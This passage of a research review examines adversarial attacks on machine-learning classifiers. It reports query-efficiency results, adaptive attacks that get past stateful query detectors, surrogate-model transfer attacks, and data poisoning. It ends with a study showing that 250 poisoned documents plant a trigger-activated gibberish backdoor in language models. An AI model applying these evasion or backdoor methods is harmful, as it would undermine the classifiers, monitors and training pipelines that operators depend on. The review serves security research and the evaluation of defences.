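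The survey also found unfair baselines. One attack, ODS-RGF, used four surrogate models and needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the older Square attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square attack the same four surrogates. They first tried images that fooled the surrogates, then ran the Square attack only on those that didn't also fool the target. This succeeded every time and needed an average of 117 queries, less than a tenth of the ODS-RGF average.

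The surrogates in that experiment reduced the query count by a factor of 20, but Suya and colleagues place ODS-RGF among the attacks whose surrogates are trained on data very similar to the target's. An attacker without access to comparable data should expect a smaller reduction. Keeping a training set secret can therefore increase the number of queries an evasion attack needs, even if no one plans to poison the data.

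Suya and colleagues also object to comparing transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps run on the attacker's own computer. When they let one attack run longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished sooner than another attack limited to 40 steps. They also recommend harder tests, because untargeted attacks on undefended models succeed so often that it is hard to tell which method is better.

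Their classification covers only attacks at inference time. They acknowledge that an attacker who combined these attacks with poisoning could be "extremely potent", but leave the combination out. The query counts therefore apply to a model that stays fixed while the attacker studies it.

### Detecting series of similar queries

Query attacks submit hundreds or thousands of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom do. An operator can store past queries, compare each new query with them, and reject it or ban the account if it is too similar to an earlier one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the same approach as a defence against people who query a model to copy it.

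Blacklight, one of the best-known systems, rounds an image's pixel values, computes short fingerprints of many segments, and rejects the query if enough of them match those of an earlier query. It compares queries from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. Its designers clear the stored fingerprints about once a day. They estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

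*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests of six standard attacks against the Blacklight defence on three image datasets. None of the attacks succeeded even once. Randomly rotating, shifting or zooming each query, a known way to avoid detection, helped the Square attack somewhat but did almost nothing for the others.

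Feng and colleagues then designed an attack that adapts to the rejections. The attacker first submits pairs of similar queries to find how far apart two inputs must be for the system to accept both. The attacker then spaces later queries just far enough apart, and redraws any that the system still rejects. The table gives their results for Blacklight on ImageNet, with at most 100,000 queries per image. The averages cover successful attacks only.

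| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Standard success | Adaptive success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-direction gradient | Scores | Chosen class | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong class | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Label | Any wrong class | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Chosen class | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label | Chosen class | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
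| Boundary | Label | Any wrong class | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

When the attacker could see the classifier's scores, the adaptive attack regained all the success it had lost to detection. The gradient attack needed about as many queries as Ilyas and colleagues had used against an undefended model, although the two experiments used different classifiers. Detection was more useful when the attacker could see only labels, as half of the targeted attacks still failed. However, QEBA reached a 93% success rate on a dataset of faces. On every dataset, at least one adaptive attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against each detector that rejects queries. Feng and colleagues estimated that the added queries cost $1 to $18.

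An older system bans accounts instead of rejecting queries and compares only queries from the same account. It did little to stop an attacker with spare accounts: ordinary attacks succeeded with between 2 and 21 accounts on average, including those used to learn how the system worked.

Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made it stricter, but every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The change also increased the share of harmless queries it rejected from 0.2% to 0.9%, which would mean 7,000 more rejections a day on a service that receives a million harmless queries daily.

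Newer detectors use more than the similarity between queries. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build a graph of how each query relates to earlier ones, and report better results than previous systems against both ordinary and adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues also examine how the model's scores change over a series of queries. Successive frames from a security camera look alike, but in an attack each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores are correlated over time. Their system detected every attack in some tests, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, and they say it withstands the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues.

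Blacklight's designers made a similar claim about the adaptive attacks known at the time, so independent researchers need to test these results by trying to break the new systems. A 6% false-positive rate may also be too high. If one in 1,000 cases were an attack, a detector with that rate would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack.

There is less evidence outside image recognition. *MalProtect*, a 2023 study of malware detectors, found that a query attack evaded models with other defences but no query-series detection more than 70% of the time on average. Earlier query-series detectors made little difference, and evasion stayed above 60% in most cases. The system that *MalProtect* introduces kept peak evasion to about 18% in its designers' own evaluation.

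### Counting the queries that get flagged

The counts so far treat every query as equally expensive. But a photo-sharing site will simply publish a holiday picture, whereas it may suspend the account of someone who uploads a picture its filter flags as pornographic. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the penalty for a flagged one.

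The classifier flagged at least half the queries in every label-only attack tested, and 84% in the Boundary attack. Score-based attacks have an even higher share of flagged queries, because they usually start from the forbidden image and keep submitting flagged inputs until they succeed. Access to scores reduces the number of queries an attacker needs but can make each query more likely to be flagged.

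Debenedetti and colleagues changed how the attacker measures the distance to the boundary to reduce the number of flags. They compare the problem to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. Binary search finds the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length in about ten queries, but about half of them are flagged. Starting from the harmless end and moving in steps of a thousandth takes up to 1,000 queries, but the attacker can stop at the first flag. As a compromise, the attacker can take large steps until the first flag and then small steps within the last interval, which uses at most about 63 queries and two flags.

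The next table shows how full line searches affected the attacks on ImageNet. The figures for the stealthy versions are approximate because they combine the reported medians and ratios.

| Attack | Flagged, original | Flagged, stealthy | Not flagged, original | Not flagged, stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 | 103 | 84 | 290 |
| OPT | 4,975 | 686 | 4,756 | 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 611 | 799 | 1.1 million |

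Making RayS stealthy is a good trade for the attacker, since it avoids 141 flagged queries by adding about 200 harmless ones. HopSkipJump gains much less, because most of its queries test random directions near the boundary, and about half of those will be flagged in any order. Its stealthy version is worthwhile only if a flagged query is more than about 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks give no weight to harmless queries while generating millions of them, and proposes attacks that minimise the total weight of all queries instead.

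Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real penalties for flagged queries from platforms' published rules. In 2023, Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. They concluded that one account could make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many harmless queries as flagged ones.

A daily limit makes an attack slower or requires more accounts, but doesn't raise the number of queries needed. At 2,400 queries a day, one account would need more than three years for the median label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, about five days for their attack that uses all the scores, and a few hours for RayS. Rate limits were therefore far more effective against the attacks of 2018 than they would be against the best untargeted attacks now. An attacker can also split the queries among several accounts, unless the operator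 can link those accounts.

To test a real product, Debenedetti and colleagues ran RayS on 200 images against a commercial nudity detector. The ordinary version needed 172 flagged queries and the stealthy one 79, out of 311 in total. Under Facebook's rule of seven violations, the ordinary version would take about 25 accounts and the stealthy one about 12. The median change was 32 on the 255-point scale, four times as large as in the laboratory and easy to see, although the pictures remained recognisably indecent. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect the changes were larger because the service accepts only whole-number colour values, which prevents very small adjustments.

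Eykholt and colleagues doubt that such stealth is enough, because even a few hundred bad queries can alert a defender. That is plausible when a company is watching its own network for intrusions, but less so when a spammer sends test messages to a personal account, where a flagged query goes into the spam folder with the rest of the spam.

An attacker can avoid all flags by crafting the input on a surrogate model and sending the target only the finished version. But an attacker who trains the surrogate on the target's answers will still trigger some flags, because they have to submit bad examples to find out how the target labels them.

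## Laboratory attacks that cannot query the classifier

An attacker who trains a surrogate on public data sends no queries for the operator to flag. But the attacker also gets no feedback, and may not learn that the surrogate was a poor match until the attack fails. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that uses a classifier to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone who wants drugs has a reason to fool the classifier, but can't experiment with it and doesn't know which categories of pain it uses.

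### Why an input crafted on one model can fool another

Attacks of this kind depend entirely on transfer. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's error at an input x, and g_t the gradient of the target's error. If the attacker moves x a short distance r along g_s, the target's error rises by about

r · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew g_t would move along it, and cos θ would be 1. Anyone else has to move x about 1/cos θ times as far for the same effect, provided the target's error keeps rising at a steady rate.

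For an image with 150,528 colour values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with any given gradient. A surrogate whose gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with the target's would be a poor copy, but an attacker using it would need a change only ten times the ideal size, compared with nearly 400 times for a random direction. An attacker with a mediocre surrogate can therefore often compensate by making larger changes, if the product and its users will tolerate them.

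It is less clear why separately trained models have similar gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the reasons unknown, but describes a 2019 proposal by Andrew Ilyas and co-authors that the cause lies in the data. On this view, models of many designs learn patterns in the data that help predict the class but that a small change can erase or imitate. For example, two mail filters trained on different people's inboxes might both learn that a quoted reply at the bottom of a message signals legitimate mail. A spammer who found this pattern in one filter could exploit it in the other.

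The survey also notes that inputs designed to produce a specific wrong class on one model rarely produce that class on another, although they may still cause some error.

An attack built on a surrogate model can transfer less well if the surrogate differs from the target classifier in any of four ways. A surrogate trained on different data may learn different accidental patterns, and one with different classes has different decision boundaries. Architecture also affects which patterns a model learns, and the balance of its training set affects how readily it assigns inputs to the rarer class.

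### Surrogates trained on twenty images

Li and colleagues investigated how little data an attacker needs. According to them, nobody had previously studied a practical attack in the no-box setting. They trained each surrogate on at most 20 images from two classes, including the image they wanted to alter.

An ordinary classifier memorises so small a training set and learns little that applies to other images. Li and colleagues therefore used auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and then produce another image from the compressed version. They tried three training tasks:

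- **Rotation.** The network receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to produce it upright.
- **Jigsaw.** The network receives an image cut into four shuffled tiles and has to reassemble it.
- **Prototype.** One image from each class serves as its prototype, and the network has to turn every image into the prototype of its class.

Of the three tasks, only the third needs labels, and it forces the network to tell the classes apart. Training minimises the average of ‖h(x) − p_y‖², where h(x) is the network's output and p_y is the prototype of class y. The attacker then alters x to move the output away from the prototype of x's class and towards the other prototype. A second step improves transfer by enlarging the change in the network's compressed version of the image. The strongest surrogates had 20 output branches, each with its own pair of prototypes.

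Li and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs and submitted them to eight classifiers. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy, so lower figures are better for the attacker. The two limits on how much each colour value could change are given as shares of its range.

| Surrogate | Training images | Accuracy, 10% limit | Accuracy, 8% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | – | 87.6% | 87.6% |
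| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder | 20 | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Jigsaw | 20 | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Rotation | 20 | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Prototype, 20 branches | 20 | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| Classifier with the targets' training data | 1.2 million | 36.3% | 39.2% |

At the 10% limit, the best small surrogates did more damage on seven of the eight classifiers than a surrogate trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets. But at the 8% limit, the full-data surrogate did more damage on six of the eight. The full-data attack also seems to have been at a disadvantage, since Li and colleagues describe it as 300 ordinary gradient steps, without the second step they gave their own surrogates. The table shows that an attacker with 20 images can make good classifiers wrong more often than right, though it doesn't show that 20 images work as well as 1.2 million.

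Both limits allow large changes. Ilyas and colleagues allowed 5% for their query attacks, and RayS used about 3%. Li and colleagues say that at 10% the altered photographs may show artefacts resembling moiré patterns.

They also tested Clarifai's commercial service for recognising celebrities. Each surrogate learned from ten photographs of two people. The service had identified all the original faces correctly, but its accuracy on the altered ones was 15.4% at the 10% limit and 33.7% at the 8% limit. When the surrogate was a face-recognition model trained on millions of images, accuracy fell to 14.3% and 21.9%. The additional data made almost no difference at the 10% limit but a substantial one at the 8% limit. An attack counted as successful whenever the service failed to recognise the person. Getting the service to name a chosen celebrity instead would presumably be much harder, because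 targeted attacks transfer poorly.

### A thousand images against a complete training set

In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks using one example per class had a success rate only about 3% below that of attacks using the target's complete training data.

The attack relies on the first layers of a neural network, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures. A surrogate network trained on a few images can learn these layers reasonably well, even if its later layers are useless. The attacker picks a "guide" image from another class and alters the original image until the surrogate's early layers respond to it much as they do to the guide.

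The surrogate's early layers will still differ somewhat from the target's. Suppose the surrogate's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, and the target's first layer uses W + WA, where A is an unknown error. Then

(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax),

so an error in the weights has the same effect as a change to the input. The attacker can therefore imitate an unknown target by disturbing the surrogate's inputs. Sun and colleagues search for the disturbance that does most to spoil the attack, then adjust the image so that the attack works anyway. They call this method the Error TransFormer.

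The surrogate's training data were 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which has the same source and the same 1,000 classes as the targets' training data. The altered photographs reduced the average accuracy of seven classifiers from 67.0% to 17.4%, again with a 10% limit. A standard gradient attack on a surrogate trained on the full training set reduced it to 14.3%, about three percentage points lower.

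Three other attacks using the full training set did better than the standard one, and the best of them reduced accuracy to 9.7%. The gap between the best attacks with and without the full set was therefore nearly eight points. This may understate the value of the training data, because Sun and colleagues didn't report results for their own method with the full set.

They also report doing much better than Li and colleagues' attack, which left the same seven classifiers with an average accuracy of 29.3%. But for six of the seven, the accuracies they give for the older attack match those in Li and colleagues' paper to two decimal places. Li and colleagues used different photographs, of which the seven classifiers got 87% right before the attack. Relative to the starting accuracy in each study, the newer attack reduced accuracy by 74% and the older one by 66%, so the improvement is smaller than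 it looks.

The most useful result for judging the value of data is a test in which Sun and colleagues varied the number of images available to the attacker:

| Images | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets' accuracy | 39.4% | 29.9% | 25.4% | 23.2% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 15.8% | 14.2% |

The first ten images let the attacker lower classification accuracy by about 37 points, and the next 9,990 lowered it by about 16 more. With 10,000 images, the attack did as well as the standard attack did with 1.2 million.

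The images did not need labels either. A surrogate trained on 1,000 unlabelled photographs reduced accuracy to 18.1%. In another test, accuracy fell to 16.0% when the surrogate was trained on a different public collection, STL-10, and the attacker had only two photographs of the same kind as the target's. Keeping a training set secret gives a classifier little protection if attackers can use any large collection of photographs instead.

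### When the surrogate doesn't match

Both groups attacked classifiers of ordinary photographs, for which comparable images are easy to find and the classes are public. Richards and colleagues tested attackers who have to guess the classes and may have few or none of the target's training images. They gave the surrogate and the target half of a dataset's classes each, then varied how many classes the two shared and how many training images they had in common within those classes. Both models had the same architecture and amount of data. The attack used up to 1,000 gradient steps and sent nothing to the target beforehand.

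More overlap didn't always help the attacker. The table shows the correlation between overlap and attack success on four public image datasets.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Knowing more of the training images clearly helped the attacker on the two larger datasets, which have 100 classes each, but was associated with less success on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for why the direction of the effect changed. They also found that results on the larger datasets varied more between runs when fewer classes were shared, so the attacker couldn't tell in advance whether a particular surrogate would work.

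The researchers then designed an attack that reduces this uncertainty. At each step, the attacker hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, computes the best change, and averages the result over 100 such selections. This keeps the altered input from depending on a class that the target may not have. With this attack, success hardly depended on the number of shared classes and rose steadily with the number of shared images. An attacker can therefore split their own data between two models, use one to attack the other, and get a reasonable lower bound on success without querying the target. The study's attacks took about 3,700 GPU-hours, though an attacker would need to test only the least favourable case.

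Raff and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that attackers with imperfect knowledge succeed at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. The 33% figure isn't quite right, because one combination of overlaps on Mini-ImageNet gave 35%. In addition, Richards and colleagues define success as the drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points. A classifier that is right 70% of the time can lose at most 70 points, so a drop of 33 points would be nearly half the maximum.

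Raff and colleagues also argue that black-box attackers should do even worse because they have less information. But by their own definition, a black-box attacker can submit inputs and see the answers, which the attacker in the experiments couldn't do. The figure is evidence about attackers without queries and doesn't measure how often someone running RayS would succeed.

The experiments also show limits to robust training. Richards and colleagues trained both surrogate and target on adversarial examples, the usual way to make a model robust. When the two models shared few classes, this made the target up to 5.9 percentage points worse under attack. Sun and colleagues attacked a classifier with moderate robust training. A surrogate trained on the full training set reduced its accuracy only from 55.6% to 48.1%, while their surrogate trained on 1,000 images reduced it to 29.1%. Robust training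 may protect a classifier mainly against attackers whose surrogates were trained on the same data.

### Partial knowledge and different architectures

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) also measured the value of training data to an attacker. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, they separated the attacker's knowledge of features, algorithm and training examples from the ability to change the input. They ran a targeted attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, with 100 attempts in each experiment. A white-box attacker succeeded 80% of the time. An attacker who had to train a surrogate and knew only part of the training set, though at least 70% of it, succeeded as little as 19% of the time.

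This is a steep drop for such a small loss of data. But the white-box attacker also had the model's parameters, so the drop doesn't reflect the missing training data alone. Targeted attacks also transfer worse than other kinds. In earlier work, success stayed above 80%. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier attackers expanded their training set, which produced a closer copy of the target.

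Hiding features was even more effective. Suciu and colleagues cropped the edges off the attacker's images, so the surrogate lacked some of the features the target used. The attacks still appeared to work well on the surrogate, but very few worked on the target. Commercial malware detectors often rely on undisclosed features, such as a file's reputation, and a mail filter could similarly use the sender's history. An operator who publishes the training messages but keeps those features secret may be better protected than one who does the reverse.

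In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to test large companies' classifiers with surrogates, but realised they did not know what data, class balance or architecture to use. They instead trained 72 models, covering three two-class problems (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), two image sources (Google and Bing), four class balances and three architectures. They then crafted inputs on each model, tried them on every model for the same problem, and found that architecture mattered most.

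All the attacks did better when surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if their images came from different search engines. With different architectures, most attacks almost always failed. Yet Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues each fooled seven or eight architectures using a single type of surrogate. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. An attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded if it produced any of 999 wrong answers, whereas an attack on a two-class model, which is closer to a spam filter, has to push the input over one particular boundary.

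Class balance also had a large effect. When the target's training set was 20% one class and 80% the other, inputs from the rarer class were easy to disguise as the more common one, but the reverse was extremely hard. A malware detector trained mostly on harmless files is thus vulnerable to malware disguised as harmless files. The operator can rebalance the training set, and an attacker who doesn't know the new balance may build a worse surrogate.

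The evidence on image sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared Bing surrogates attacking Google targets with Google surrogates attacking Bing targets, so the surrogate and target used different image sources in both cases. The comparison shows that the choice of source can matter, but not how much an attacker loses by using a different source from the target's.

They also tried six simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. These beat the computed attacks in about a quarter of comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. Someone without data can use edits like these, although the most effective one, the black square, also altered the images most.

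There is less evidence from commercial services. According to Alecci and colleagues, a large 2022 study by Mao and others of transfer attacks on commercial computer-vision services found that simpler surrogates didn't necessarily transfer better and that no architecture was best overall. An attacker can't tell in advance which surrogate will work against a product, but may be able to try several if failed attempts have no consequences.

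*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same approach to detectors of fake media. It examines whether robust training protects them when attacker and defender differ in dataset, architecture or both. Even in its hardest case, the attacker has a dataset for the same task, which is more than the 20 images that Li and colleagues allowed. "No-query" attackers therefore differ greatly in what they start with.

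### What secrecy takes from the attacker

A spammer can tolerate a low success rate. If a third of disguised messages get through, each success takes three messages on average. As long as failures carry no penalty, this triples the cost of evasion and the most a spammer would pay for poisoning, but both remain small. An attacker who gets only one attempt, like the patient in the hospital, is worse off. A bad surrogate may also fail on nearly every input, and then sending more copies doesn't help.

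The table shows what an attacker who cannot query the classifier loses when the operator keeps the training set secret. "Public data" means data of the same kind as the target's. The figures come from image classifiers and attacks that could change colour values by up to 10% of their range, so they are only a rough guide for mail or malware classifiers.

| What the attacker needs | Public data exists | No public data exists |
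|---|---|---|
| A usable surrogate | Little loss. With 1,000 images, Sun and colleagues left targets 3 to 8 points more accurate than full-data attacks did. | A larger but partial loss. With ten images of the attacker's own, the gap was 16 to 20 points. With no examples at all, only simple edits remain. |
| The target's classes | Often easy to guess, and known in advance for a two-class filter. | Success may vary widely between surrogates. The class-hiding attack of Richards and colleagues reduces this problem but needs training data. |
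| The class balance | Public data gives a first guess, which is wrong if the operator has rebalanced the training set. | The attacker has to guess, though Alecci and colleagues found the rarer class easy to disguise in any case. |
| The features used | Public examples don't reveal features the operator computes from private records. | The same, and Suciu and colleagues found that missing features ruined most attacks. |
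| An estimate of success | The attacker can test one of their own models against another. | A handful of examples is too few for a reliable test, so the first real attempt is the test. |

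## Laboratory attacks on training data

The amount of poisoned data an attack requires depends largely on whether the attacker wants to lower accuracy on all inputs, cause a wrong answer on one chosen input, or plant a backdoor that responds to a trigger. In published experiments, the poisoned share of the training data has ranged from several percent to less than 0.001 percent.

### Lowering accuracy on all inputs

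An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier for everyone has to move its decision boundary against the resistance of the clean data. Consider a linear classifier that answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b. Many such classifiers learn w and b by minimising the hinge loss,

ℓ = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

A clean example far enough on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss and no influence on the next training step. An example on the wrong side moves w in the direction y·x, by an amount that grows with the size of x. A few mislabelled examples with extreme feature values can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, unless those values are limited.

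Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers, adding three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The attacker knew the clean data and the learning algorithm, and the operator did nothing to clean the training set. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. The error rate rose by less than four percentage points for a classifier that tells handwritten 6s from 9s, by about nine points for one that tells dogs from fish, and by more than 30 points for one that tells spam from legitimate email in the Enron dataset.

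For idealised data with bell-shaped distributions, Suya and colleagues proved that even the best possible poison does little harm when the two classes lie far apart and vary little, and the attacker has only a small range of permissible examples. These properties largely explain why poisoning harms some of the real datasets more than others. The error rate before the attack is a poor guide to how much harm poisoning will do. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron messages closest to the boundary, which are the hardest to classify, poisoning still added more than 30 points to the error rate.

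Suya, who also led the survey of query attacks described earlier, concludes more broadly in the abstract of a talk at Florida State University that people overestimate the threat from poisoning and underestimate black-box attacks at inference time. The results on digits fit this view much better than the results on email. Still, a mail provider would soon notice a 30-point rise in error on a trustworthy set of test messages, and could go back to an older model. A smaller increase is easier to miss and can still matter. If a malware detector's error rate rose from 1% to 4%, it would make four times as many mistakes.

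### Misclassifying one chosen input

Poisoning aimed at a single input barely affects overall accuracy, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. The attacker picks a target x_t and a wrong class y_p, then alters some training examples so that learning from them has the same effect as learning that x_t belongs to y_p. One method, gradient matching, looks for small changes δᵢ that make

Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) point in the same direction as ∇ℓ(x_t, y_p),

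where both gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters. The altered images keep their correct labels and look normal, and the target itself never enters the training set.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, applied this method to CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They altered 500 of the images (1%) to try to make models misclassify 100 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight models for each pairing of picture and class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but it varied widely across the 900 pairings. About 59% of them succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

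Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models for 40 passes through the data to predict which targets would resist attack, and recorded how often each image was classified correctly after a pass. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the planes that models most consistently got right, and 94% of the time on the planes they most often got wrong. The 94% figure probably includes some images that needed no attack. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class across the whole study, a clean model already gave the attacker's answer. Xu and colleagues excluded these from a later analysis.

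Planes were a favourable case for the defender. With dogs, an attacker who altered 1% of the training images nearly always succeeded, even on the hardest targets. The difference appeared only with less poison:

| Share altered | Images altered | Success, dogs usually classified correctly | Success, dogs often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 59% | 95% |
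| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | 66% |

The measure is less reliable away from the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On a dataset with 200 classes, the images that were hardest for clean models to classify were often harder to poison, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned too little from the 500 training images in each class.

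They recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets overstates what an attacker can be sure of achieving. This is the right test for a malware author who needs to get one particular file past a detector. But an attacker who could use any of a thousand files can pick an easy one, so even the average understates that attacker's chance of success.

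### Poisoning with partial knowledge

The attacker in those experiments knew the clean training set, the architecture and the training procedure. Xu and colleagues say that attacks designed on a surrogate do much worse. Suciu and colleagues measured the difference with their own poisoning attack, StingRay.

Suppose a malware author wants an Android detector to label a malicious app harmless. In the StingRay attack, the attacker starts from a harmless app that resembles the malicious one and adds some of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests. The altered app should still receive a harmless label. The attacker discards any altered app that would noticeably damage the detector, and makes more until a surrogate for the detector misclassifies the malicious app.

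Suciu and colleagues tried StingRay on four systems, first giving the attacker full knowledge. The shares in the table are calculated from the sizes of the training sets.

| System | Average poisoned examples | Share of training set | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 0.03% | 70% |
| Android malware detector | 77 | 0.09% | 50% |
| Predictor of data breaches | 18 | 1.6% | 34% |
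| Predictor of software exploits | 7 | 0.3% | 6% |

The figure for images makes poisoning look easier than it was. StingRay fed its images to a network that had already finished its main training, in batches of 32 that each contained at least four poisoned images, and few attackers could arrange that. The exploit predictor resisted poisoning best because the attacker could post misleading tweets about software flaws but couldn't edit the vulnerability databases that supplied many of the predictor's features. Similarly, attacks on the breach predictor succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence only a few features and 63% of the time otherwise.

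Taking knowledge away from the attacker mattered far more for malware than for images:

| Attacker's limitation | Success, malware | Success, images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| Doesn't know the exact algorithm, settings or architecture | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Has only part of the training set (10% for malware, 70% for images) | 27% | 68% |
| Has only similar data from the same source | 21–29% | 62–69% |
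| Doesn't know some of the features | 3–12% | 63–71% |

Keeping features secret protected the malware detector best, as it did the digit classifier against evasion. It also misled attackers about their chances. An attacker who knew only a fifth of the features would have expected 79% of attacks to work, based on a surrogate model, but only 3% did. A poisoner would be slow to discover such a mistake because they get so little feedback.

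### Photographs poisoned by their subjects

In face recognition, the people a system is supposed to identify may poison its training data themselves. Fawkes, a program downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, and LowKey, a similar web tool, slightly alter photographs before users post them. If a company collects these photographs and trains a recognition system on them, the system should fail to recognize those users in unaltered pictures.

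Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities. One person at a time altered every training picture of themselves, about 0.2% of the training set. One standard model then misidentified these people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everybody else. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reports a stronger effect with another method, which cut accuracy on the protected users to 8%.

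A single unaltered photograph online was enough to undermine the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used the public tools to alter other people's photographs, then trained a model on the originals and the altered copies. The model recognised the poisoners as reliably as it recognised anyone else. A separate detector identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, meaning that it raised almost no false alarms and missed almost no altered photographs.

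A company could also wait for a model that resisted Fawkes. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the model its designers had used as a surrogate. An updated version from April 2021 fooled several others but failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. People who had used the old version on half their posted photographs and the new version on the other half gained almost no protection, because a model that resisted the old version could still learn their faces from the photographs altered with it.

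Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute the weakness of photo poisoning to the order of moves. The poisoner must alter a photograph before putting it online, and the company can then train its model using any later improvements. In evasion the order is reversed, because the operator commits to a model and the attacker adapts to it. This is a reason to expect less from poisoning even when the attacker has access to the training data.

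The argument is weaker for mail. A company can keep using old photographs because faces change slowly, but a mail provider that trained only on messages from before an attack would miss new kinds of spam. It also can't wait for better models if its current filter is already letting the spammer through.

### Backdoors and the number of poisoned documents

An attacker should need less poisoned data to plant a backdoor than to lower a model's overall accuracy, because if the trigger never appears in the clean data, no clean example counteracts the poisoned ones. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) describes a demonstration by Chen and others, who altered a small number of photographs in a face dataset. The trained model then associated a particular pair of glasses with a chosen person, so somebody else could impersonate that person by wearing them.

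Researchers usually stated the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger training sets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), using large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

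The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose after the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as success, and all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended above 200.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The poisoned share at the two ends was

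420,000 / 6 billion = 0.007%, and 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%.

The same number of documents thus had a similar effect even though their share of the data fell by a factor of 43. If the attacker had needed to control a fixed 0.1% of the data, as one earlier study assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

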